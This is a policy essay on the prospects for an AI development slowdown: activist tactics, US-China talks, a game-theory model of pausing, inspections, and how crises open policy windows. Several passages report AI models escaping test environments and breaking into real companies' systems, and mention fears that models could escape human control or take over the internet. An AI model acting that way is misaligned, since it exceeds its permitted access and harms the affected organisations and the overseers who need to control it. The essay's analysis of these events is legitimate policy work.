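A radical flank effect occurs when more extreme groups in a movement raise or lower support for its moderate groups. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). In two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, 2,772 participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group never changed, but participants supported it more when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

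A real campaign produced a similar but small change. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same British people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. The study had no comparison group that had missed the news, so other events may explain some of the rise.

Radical groups themselves lose support. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found across six experiments that extreme tactics such as blocking highways and vandalism reduced support for the movement that used them. The two findings are compatible if people can tell the groups apart.

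Leicht doubts that they could in AI safety, because the groups share funders and few outsiders can tell them apart. He also argued in March 2026 that no moderates were offering a gentler version of a pause, since centrist Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the data center bill outright. That looks less true now that Hochul has imposed her moratorium, in July, and Elissa Slotkin, a moderate, has called for a pause on advanced AI. The radicals may have caused these shifts, but hacks by AI systems and anger about power bills are at least as plausible as explanations.

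Violence is much riskier. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets but is otherwise unlikely to affect votes months later. The violence likely moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points. The range is wide, and racial politics in 1968 differed greatly from AI politics now. Nonviolent protest also worked best when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, which has not happened to protesters outside AI companies.

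Activists often cite the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that no government in her original data had withstood a nonviolent campaign in which at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people. But she studied campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence, not to pass laws in a democracy. She has since pointed out exceptions, including Bahrain, where more than 6 percent took part in an uprising that failed. A campaign that can get so many people onto the streets has probably already won over many more, so the turnout may be a sign of the campaign's strength rather than the cause of it. Smaller protests can matter too. The 1982 Nuclear Freeze march drew about 0.4 percent of Americans and still worried Ronald Reagan's aides.

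### PauseAI, Stop AI and the hunger strikers

PauseAI, founded in 2023, holds legal demonstrations and lobbies politicians. Stop AI has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and its members expect to be arrested. If the experiments' findings apply here, Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI look more reasonable, even though both groups want to halt frontier development.

That depends on the public distinguishing the groups from each other and from violent people. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from a Stop AI activist. Both groups condemned violence, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI "unequivocally" condemned the attack,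 but its opponents could now link the group to it.

Careless language causes similar trouble. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording. Supporters of a broad movement reply that organising gives angry people something better to do than attack executives. Transformer points out that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect. That is encouraging, but few climate activists think one company could kill everyone within a few years.

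Hunger strikes are radical without threatening anyone. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's office for about a month. Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office for about a week, and Denys Sheremet fasted there for about two. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's Demis Hassabis to promise to stop frontier development if the other companies did. No company stopped. Hassabis endorsed a slowdown a year later, but by then he was agreeing with Dario Amodei, and AI systems had begun breaking into other companies' computers.

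PauseAI got a quicker response from politicians with a much smaller demand. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed its open letter accusing DeepMind of breaking a safety promise when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could sign without deciding whether to pause AI, because they were only asking a company to keep its word.

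## Could support at home carry an agreement with China?

A movement strong enough to get a slowdown through Congress would still need a president willing to negotiate with China and a Chinese government willing to accept limits. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to slow its development.

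### What Trump and Xi agreed

At the Washington summit in September, the two governments set up a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The name is confusing because Trump calls all AI "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders would use his term, but the Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), kept "artificial intelligence". The dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

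They also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it. For example, it is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing if an American model escaped a test and broke into a Chinese company, the way an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July. Officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

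The Dialogue's next meeting was due by November. Early that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of November 17, the talks had not happened. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, but neither the Chinese account of their meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mentioned a session of the Dialogue, so it is unclear whether the Dialogue met on time.

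According to Bessent, the Shenzhen summit produced an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much weaker, since it would let a drone choose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention a military pledge. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

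None of this limits AI development. A country could report every incident, keep a human in charge of every attack, and still train the largest model it could afford. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that Bessent's plan for the Dialogue came "without a commitment to slow AI development".

Talks can still lead to an agreement. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, weeks before they agreed on the test ban. But Kennedy and Khrushchev both already wanted a test ban, whereas Trump has said he does not want a slowdown.

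### Trump's reasons for refusing

At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). About a week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported, and announced the six-company voluntary accord instead. In Shenzhen he told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation that held AI back, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

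His officials have given two other reasons. Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says people are already using in cyberattacks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, objects to international control in principle, and Stan quotes him warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

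Bessent's argument is reasonable but incomplete. A country with better models can find and fix weaknesses in its own software before an enemy exploits them, and it can spend some time on safety without losing its lead. But a lead doesn't protect a country that loses control of its own model. Trump's stated reasons are mostly about China winning, so evidence that American models are dangerous might do more to change his mind than assurances about Chinese behaviour.

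Kreps and colleagues' work on hawks suggests that if Trump did change his mind, he might get a treaty through the Senate with fewer concessions than a Democrat would need. But his reputation as a hawk on China is mixed. In Shenzhen he called Xi "my friend" and said the two countries would never have a problem while both men were in charge (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A senator who distrusts China might want someone more suspicious of Beijing to vouch for the deal.

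Trump could also seek senators' support by negotiating an AI agreement together with farm sales. An AI agreement alone gives hardly any organised group an immediate benefit, but adding soybean sales would give farm-state Republicans a reason to vote for the package. Trump asked Xi to buy more American farm products, and a consultant told Ng that such a deal would help Trump in agricultural states after the Republican losses in the midterms. However, Trump could take the soybean deal and leave AI out, which is roughly what has happened at the 2026 summits.

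### How much support is there in China?

Chinese officials sound much keener on cooperation than Trump does. They called the new dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). A research centre at Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising after the May summit.

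In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. These measures could range from labels on generated images to limits on training.

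Some of China's best-known scientists have gone further. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao joined Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

Chinese companies have the same reasons to resist limits as American ones. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. American export controls have also given China's chip industry a protected market. Bessent says Chinese customers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they are allowed to buy, because China is building its own. A joint cap on chips would hurt the Chinese firms trying to replace Nvidia.

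Outsiders can't weigh these groups against each other with much confidence. China has no contested elections or independent campaign groups, and its press does not report arguments among the leadership. Publication in Qiushi shows that the Party allows an author to warn about extinction, but not that the security services would let American inspectors into a data center. Supporting a slowdown is also easier for the country that is behind, because it would get time to catch up. American sceptics can therefore dismiss every Chinese warning as a tactic.

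Actions with a downside for China would give sceptics better evidence that its worry is sincere. It could, for example, delay one of its own models or give foreign scientists the details of an embarrassing accident. A government that was only pretending to worry would have less reason to do either.

### When would a country pause out of self-interest?

Many critics of a moratorium say that each country gains by racing whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) uses game theory to argue that this depends on how bad losing control would be. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but readers can check the mathematics.

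In the model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. A country gets a payoff of 1 if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, and 1 − *W* if its rival does. *W* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much it matters who wins. If the winner loses control, both countries get −*C*. The winner has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. But racing is faster, so it improves a country's chance of beating a rival that pauses.

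Suppose a country would win with probability *P* if both sides behaved alike. Let *r* be the risk of losing control after racing, and let *σ* measure uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better response when

*C* ≥ (*W* / *r*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

For two evenly matched countries, *P* is 0.5. If *W* = 1, meaning that losing the race is worth nothing, and *r* = 0.15 and *σ* = 0.1, a country can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent by racing while its rival pauses. The formula then gives a threshold of 1.59. The paper's second formula applies to a country whose rival races. Under that formula, with the same numbers, the country should pause only if *C* is at least 8.86.

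Suppose *C* is 4. If the United States races while China pauses, it wins 82 percent of the time. Each win is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 on average, so the American payoff is 0.82 × 0.25, or about 0.20. The other three payoffs are calculated the same way.

| American payoff when *C* = 4 | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| United States races | 0.20 | −0.18 |

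The United States does best by copying China. If China pauses, the United States gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.20 by racing, but it should race if China races. China faces the same choice, so each country would pause if it could be sure the other would too. Verification is most valuable in this situation, because neither country wants to cheat if the other complies.

If *C* were below 1.59, each country would race even against a rival that had paused, and both would end up worse off than if they had paused together. Inspectors could detect the cheating, but preventing it would require penalties. If *C* were above 8.86, each country would pause whatever the other did.

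A threshold of 1.59 means that the gap in value between losing the race and losing control must be about 1.6 times the gap between winning the race and losing it. Anyone who expects loss of control to mean extinction will think this is easily met. An official who expects an expensive accident, or who thinks Chinese domination would be nearly as bad as extinction, may disagree.

The result also depends heavily on the model's assumption that a country can gain speed only by accepting more danger. Under that assumption, racing with little risk gives little advantage. If racing carried a risk of one in a thousand, it would raise the chance of winning only from 50 to 50.25 percent, and a country would still pause for any *C* above about 4. But a real pause loses time even when the danger is small. If racing still gave an 82 percent chance of winning but carried a risk of only 2 percent, the threshold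 for *C* would rise from 1.59 to 18.4. A sceptic who thinks the risk is small can therefore accept the game theory and still refuse to pause.

The "pause" in the model is also less restrictive than most proposals. When both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and gets the full benefit. This is closer to Plan A than to MIRI's draft, which might keep everyone from building it for decades.

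An American lead could also make an agreement harder to sustain. If the United States would win 80 percent of the time when both sides behaved alike, it should keep to a shared pause for almost any positive *C*, but China's threshold would rise from 1.59 to 3.14 because racing would lift its chance of winning from 20 to 53 percent. American chip controls, which the administration tightened three days before the Shenzhen summit, might therefore make China less willing to keep to a pause. But a China with too few chips to race would have less to give up by pausing.

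Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single decision-maker, which is their most relevant simplification for domestic politics. They acknowledge this, noting that a governing party facing an election every four years may sacrifice the national interest. They also argue that governments increasingly perceive a high *C*, citing polls, open letters and Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI testing. Trump revoked that order, so a government's perception can change with one election.

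There are ways to make a pause attractive besides frightening people. Halving *W* to 0.5 cuts the threshold for evenly matched countries from 1.59 to 0.29. A deal that guaranteed both countries a share of AI's benefits would make losing the race less frightening, so it could win over officials who are only moderately worried about losing control.

### Voters, advisers or a common enemy

Advocates disagree about whom they have to convince. Public pressure has the best historical record, since it helped push Kennedy toward the test ban and Reagan into missile talks. But those campaigns had years to grow, and AI still matters less to most voters than the economy.

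Public pressure also works mainly on the American side, because Chinese citizens can't safely march against their government's AI policy. Chinese leaders would have less reason to offer anything in return for a slowdown if they thought American voters were about to force one. Campaigners can reduce this problem by demanding a shared limit rather than an American one, as the Nuclear Freeze did.

Rufo Guerreschi, who runs the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, would rather persuade about a dozen people who could influence Trump. His targets include Vice President JD Vance, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Steve Bannon. The coalition has written a memo of more than 350 pages with psychological and philosophical profiles of such people, based on 517 articles and videos. It has raised $60,000 from one funder and spent little. Guerreschi hopes to appeal to Trump's liking for big deals, and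 points out that the United States proposed the original Baruch Plan on the day Trump was born.

A president can open negotiations without waiting for voters, and many Republicans would probably follow Trump if he endorsed a treaty. He might win over the eleven Republican senators needed to approve it. Without his support, there is little hope of a deal before he leaves office in 2029, because Congress can't negotiate in his place.

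The events of September are discouraging, however. Altman and Musk, both on Guerreschi's list, publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's call to pace the frontier, and Bannon appeared at an event calling for stronger oversight. Within weeks, Trump rejected cooperation with China. This is an imperfect test, since Altman, Musk and Bannon weren't mainly asking for a treaty with China, but it suggests that Trump's advisers and acquaintances can worry about AI without changing what he does. A deal that depended on one president's enthusiasm would also be easy for his successor to drop, and he could lose interest himself, as Truman did within months with the first Baruch Plan.

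MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares an agreement to a wartime alliance. Rivals have often fought together against a more urgent threat. Britain and the United States joined the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. The comparison also helps explain why countries might accept enormous costs. The United States spent more than 40 percent of its GDP on the Second World War at the peak, and MIRI expects preventing superintelligence to cost far less.

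MIRI concedes that superintelligence is not a clear, external enemy, but expects the danger to become clearer. Its examples also leave out cases where countries facing a shared threat failed to form an alliance. In the summer of 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union all had reason to fear Hitler, but they distrusted one another too much to agree, and Stalin signed a pact with Germany instead. Britain and the Soviet Union became allies only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

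The AI threat is harder to share in one respect, because each government hopes to use the technology against the other. An army can't recruit the enemy invading it, but a government that fears Chinese AI can respond by building more of its own. Bessent reasoned similarly when he argued that American companies must keep their lead because of dangerous Chinese models. The wartime comparison could persuade him only if he feared American models too.

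Wartime allies also added to their weapons, whereas MIRI wants countries to give up the most useful new one. Even so, wartime cooperation was fragile. In 1941, Chinese Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army while the two sides were allied against Japan. An AI agreement would have to survive similar suspicion for decades, with no visible enemy to remind people why they had joined.

### Would inspections win votes or lose them?

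Verification could widen the range of agreements that could win approval in the United States by reducing the fear that China would take the lead. It would also give hawkish senators a reason to support an agreement other than China's promises.

It would do less to convince Trump. He wants the United States to stay ahead, and even a perfectly verified limit would stop it from pulling further ahead. Kratsios might object to the inspectors themselves, especially if they worked for an international agency. He could perhaps tolerate an arrangement in which the two countries inspected each other and no third body gave orders.

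Security agencies would probably be alarmed by a proposal to let Chinese inspectors into American data centers. When the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept broad inspections in 1987, American officials and contractors backed away from their own demand for them. Few officials would want to argue for inspections in late 2026, when the atmosphere is worse for them than for most kinds of cooperation. Ng reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned shortly before the Shenzhen summit over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. That week, the administration moved to restrict Chinese customers' access to advanced chips in overseas data centers.

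Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted outside inspection in principle, promising to give evaluators the same access as employees. But those evaluators would be checking safety for an American audience. A Chinese inspector who saw how a company arranged its chips or trained its models could help a competitor, and the company would have no easy way to undo the leak.

Voters who felt slightly better about a deal because it included inspections would rarely tell a senator so, while the intelligence agencies and a handful of companies would object immediately and in detail. So announcing intrusive inspections would probably lose more support at first than it won. Monitoring satellite images, electricity records and chip sales would cause much less alarm, but would also reassure fewer people, because it can't show what a data center's chips are computing.

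A nuclear testing treaty is an encouraging precedent for getting past this stage. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests, but the Senate did not approve it for 16 years, largely because of doubts about verification. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion. The governments then agreed on new monitoring rules, and in 1990 the Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0. The Cold War was ending by then, which must have helped, but the experiment gave officials practice at admitting a rival's scientists without losing secrets.

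The Super Intelligence Dialogue could try something similar. American and Chinese engineers could build a small data center with nothing secret in it, then test whether inspectors from each country could detect a forbidden training run. Trump could approve the experiment without agreeing to slow anything down. If it worked, the intelligence agencies could tell senators specifically what inspectors could detect and what else they would learn while inspecting.

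## Should advocates build support step by step or prepare for a crisis?

An inspection experiment with China could take years, and people who want a slowdown must decide what to do in the meantime. They could pass modest laws and strengthen them later. Or they could assume that only a disaster will make a costly measure possible, and prepare the bill, the inspectors and the allies in advance. American drug law grew through both small steps and disasters, but it took more than 50 years.

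### When problems, proposals and politics meet

In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the federal government to find out why Congress takes up some ideas and ignores others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three "streams" that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, troubles such as rising prices or plane crashes compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

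Policy changes when someone joins all three streams (problems, proposals and politics) during a brief opening, which Kingdon called a policy window. An accident or an election can open one. The policy entrepreneur who joins the streams has often had a favourite proposal for years and needed a problem to attach it to. Someone who starts writing a proposal after the accident will probably finish after attention has moved on.

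Getting an issue onto the agenda is also different from getting a law passed. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes later research that separates an "agenda window", when officials take up a problem and a proposal, from a "decision window", when supporters need the power to adopt it. Veto points and party numbers matter most in the decision window.

Kingdon's account explains past laws better than it predicts new ones, partly because it is easy to say, once a law has passed, that a policy window was open. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, also acknowledges a common criticism that researchers who use the account don't define and measure its concepts consistently.

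*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examines natural disasters and industrial accidents as one way that policy windows open. Most of the events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field, but they did not reliably lead to new policy. According to Signé, Birkland found that the effect depends on whether the public already cared about the subject, whether the causes and harms were clear, and whether organised groups were ready to act. After earthquakes, for example, engineers and seismologists pressed Congress to reduce the damage from the next one. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, so Congress talked mostly about relief.

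Groups that would lose from a new law try to limit the political effect of a crisis. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the industry could argue that the safety systems had worked, because the containment building held in most of the radiation. Misinformation and political polarisation may also weaken a crisis's political effect, as *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* suggests happened with COVID-19.

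### What the 2026 break-ins changed

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview worried some members of Congress in the first half of 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It demonstrated a danger without causing an accident, and the federal response was mild. Donald Trump's June order invited companies to give security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The timing suggests that Mythos influenced the order but doesn't prove it.

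The break-ins that summer were much more like the accidents Birkland studied. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. These events gave advocates an easy story to tell, which Birkland considers one of the main uses of a focusing event.

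Bills quickly followed OpenAI's disclosure. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) appeared days later, on July 23. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, tried to add rules on containing models to that existing bill. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that by October Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents.

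The most powerful senators may have responded more to a resignation than to the hacks. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were then negotiating a safety bill largely because of that warning, according to sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Less than three weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan talks had stalled.

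*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably until the new Congress met. He made an exception for his own bill, which would require a kill switch but leave companies in control of it.

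The break-ins therefore created an opportunity to put the issue on the agenda, but not to get a decision on it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition, which the hacks had not changed. He preferred the voluntary accord of September 29.

In early September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which has the state designate independent organisations to assess the risks of frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, well before the hacks. The hacks may have helped the bills pass, but the sponsors could use that opportunity only because the bills were nearly finished.

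| Response | Date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order on early access to models | June 2026 | Nothing; companies choose whether to take part |
| California's SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | The state must designate independent assessors by January 2028 |
| California's AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | The state must open its register of auditors by January 2029 |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Nothing legally; companies promise controls and outside audits |
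| SAFE AI Act | Draft, December 2026 | Government evaluators inside companies, if Congress passes it |

Attention lasted longer than one might have expected. On December 3, the White House published deadlines for the accord. The six companies promised to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

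Legislators also became more ambitious after the midterms. In June, the leading House draft would not have let the government stop anyone from training a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The strongest is the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and one Republican. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Officials could use those powers to impose a real slowdown.

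The election probably explains part of this change, since Democrats will soon control both chambers. But the break-ins had given Democrats a reason to write detailed bills before they had the votes to pass them. The president, who would have to sign those bills, has not changed his mind.

### The case for steps

A modest law can create its own supporters, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell showed how Social Security gave older Americans the money, free time and motive to become active in politics. They then defended the program against cuts. Officials who run a program also learn where it fails, and can tell legislators what to fix.

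Drug regulation shows how earlier work helps in a crisis. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mainly punished false labels and did not require safety testing. In 1937, a Tennessee company dissolved a drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide, which killed more than 100 people. Federal inspectors tracked down most of the remaining bottles, but they could legally seize them only because the label was false: "elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol, and it did not. The inspectors could therefore show Congress what power they lacked. Reformers had been promoting a stronger bill since 1933, and in June 1938 Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

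AI laws could work in a similar way. Incident reports under SB 53 could show which failures are common, and California's registered auditors would have a commercial reason to oppose repeal. Placing government evaluators inside AI companies and inspecting domestic data centers would give inspectors the experience they need to inspect data centers in China under a verified agreement.

Steps may also meet less resistance. Signé describes "salami tactics", in which reformers cut a large change into pieces so that officials commit to each one before they see the whole. This works badly when opponents are paying attention. Dean Ball, for example, criticised even Trump's voluntary order because he thought it would lead to licensing. A reformer caught hiding the next step will also find it harder to convince a wavering senator that an inspection bill is only about inspection.

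The usual objection to building support step by step is that small wins make people feel the problem is solved. The 1963 test ban had this effect on the peace movement by removing fallout from children's milk. California is some evidence against this worry, because legislators returned to outside audits a year after SB 53 left them out.

Slowness is a more serious problem. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and California's register of auditors may not open until 2029. LaCasse notes that neither new law requires companies to be able to shut their models down. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its provisions would take 18 months to start, which means September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. If Dario Amodei was even roughly right in September 2026 that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within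 a year, a strategy that needs three or four rounds of legislation is too slow.

### The case for preparing

Congress's response to the Exxon Valdez oil spill shows what preparation can achieve. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and bills kept failing, partly because members disagreed about whether federal law should override stricter state laws. In March 1989, the tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later, by 99 votes to 0 in the Senate and 360 to 0 in the House. The act made companies pay much more for spills, required new tankers to have double hulls and let states keep tougher rules.

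When the spill happened, legislators already knew which provisions were in dispute and had draft language for most of them. Legislators working on AI are also arguing about whether federal law should override stronger state laws. All three December bills would leave those state laws in place, which could remove one obstacle before the next incident.

A slowdown would need more preparation than an oil spill law. A bill would have to define which training runs it covers, and engineers would have to test ways to monitor chips without exposing a company's secrets. Unions, churches and parents' groups would need to agree on a text in advance, because they would have little time to negotiate one after an accident. Supporters would also have to persuade some Republicans to sponsor it before Trump attacked it. Most of this work is useful even if no disaster comes. Better monitoring methods, for instance,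 would help if negotiators reached an agreement with China in calmer conditions.

But prepared proposals can become outdated. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, after the September accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson said new technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and solutions in an earlier report from the House's AI task force. Johnson had political reasons to dismiss them, but a cap based on computing power does weaken as training methods improve. Drafters of emergency bills would need to update them every few months.

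Advocates who prepare for a crisis also can't choose which kind occurs. Signé cites research by the political scientist Daniel Schiff, who found that public attention to AI influenced policymakers when it concerned the economy but not when it concerned ethics. By that logic, an AI system that shut down a bank might move Congress more than one that deceived its testers. Coxon's resignation is a counterexample, since it apparently moved three senators without any economic damage, but their talks soon stalled. Advocates whose plan depends on a disaster also have to hope for one that is large enough to change policy but small enough to survive.

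### A crisis can speed AI up

Frightened governments often compete harder. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans worried that Soviet missiles could now reach them. Congress created NASA the following year and put more money into science education, while the military hurried its missile programs. John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in his 1960 campaign, but the gap turned out to favour the United States. A sudden Chinese lead in AI could have the same effect. During the Cuban missile crisis, unlike after Sputnik, both leaders saw how close they were to war, which is partly why the crisis helped produce a test ban.

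A crisis can also produce a law that doesn't fit the problem. In the early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an American drug reviewer, had used the 1938 law to keep it off the US market. Congress strengthened drug regulation in response in 1962, but the best-known change required companies to prove that drugs *worked*, although thalidomide's problem was that it was unsafe. The economist Sam Peltzman later estimated that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Other researchers attribute part of that fall to different causes, and many doctors value the requirement.

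The first AI bills after the break-ins had a similar mismatch. Liability for hacking would encourage companies to secure their tests, and a kill switch might stop an escaped model, but neither would slow the development of more capable models.

Some people in AI safety go further and argue that a government that half understands AI may be more dangerous than one that ignores it. They call this the "AGI (artificial general intelligence) awakeness valley of doom". In their view, an inattentive government might slow AI because voters are angry about jobs or chatbots. Once officials see that advanced AI could bring military dominance, they will want to get it before China does and may override those voters in the name of national security. They will hold back only if they also come to believe that nobody could control it. Safety would therefore get worse before it got better as officials learned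 more, and a campaign to alert Washington could leave officials convinced of AI's military value but not that it would be uncontrollable.

Trump's administration fits the middle of this story fairly well. It has created a Super Intelligence Force to deal with AI companies, yet Scott Bessent's answer to dangerous Chinese models is to extend the American lead. But "awakeness" combines several beliefs, as people who make the argument concede. An official can be certain that AI will be powerful and still doubt that it will escape control, and more briefings on AI's power won't resolve that doubt. Understanding the danger doesn't guarantee restraint either. American and Soviet leaders knew in 1946 what atomic bombs could do, and both governments continued their weapons programs.

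Advocates can still use the argument to decide what to say after an incident. If terrorists use an AI model to attack a power grid, many people will conclude that the government needs better AI to stop them. The case for restraint is much easier to make if the model attacks the grid against its developer's wishes. The 2026 break-ins were of this second kind, but companies could still present them as faults in test equipment. Researchers who explain within a day why a better firewall would not be enough might influence the response more than those who publish a careful report six months later.

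### What makes a measure last?

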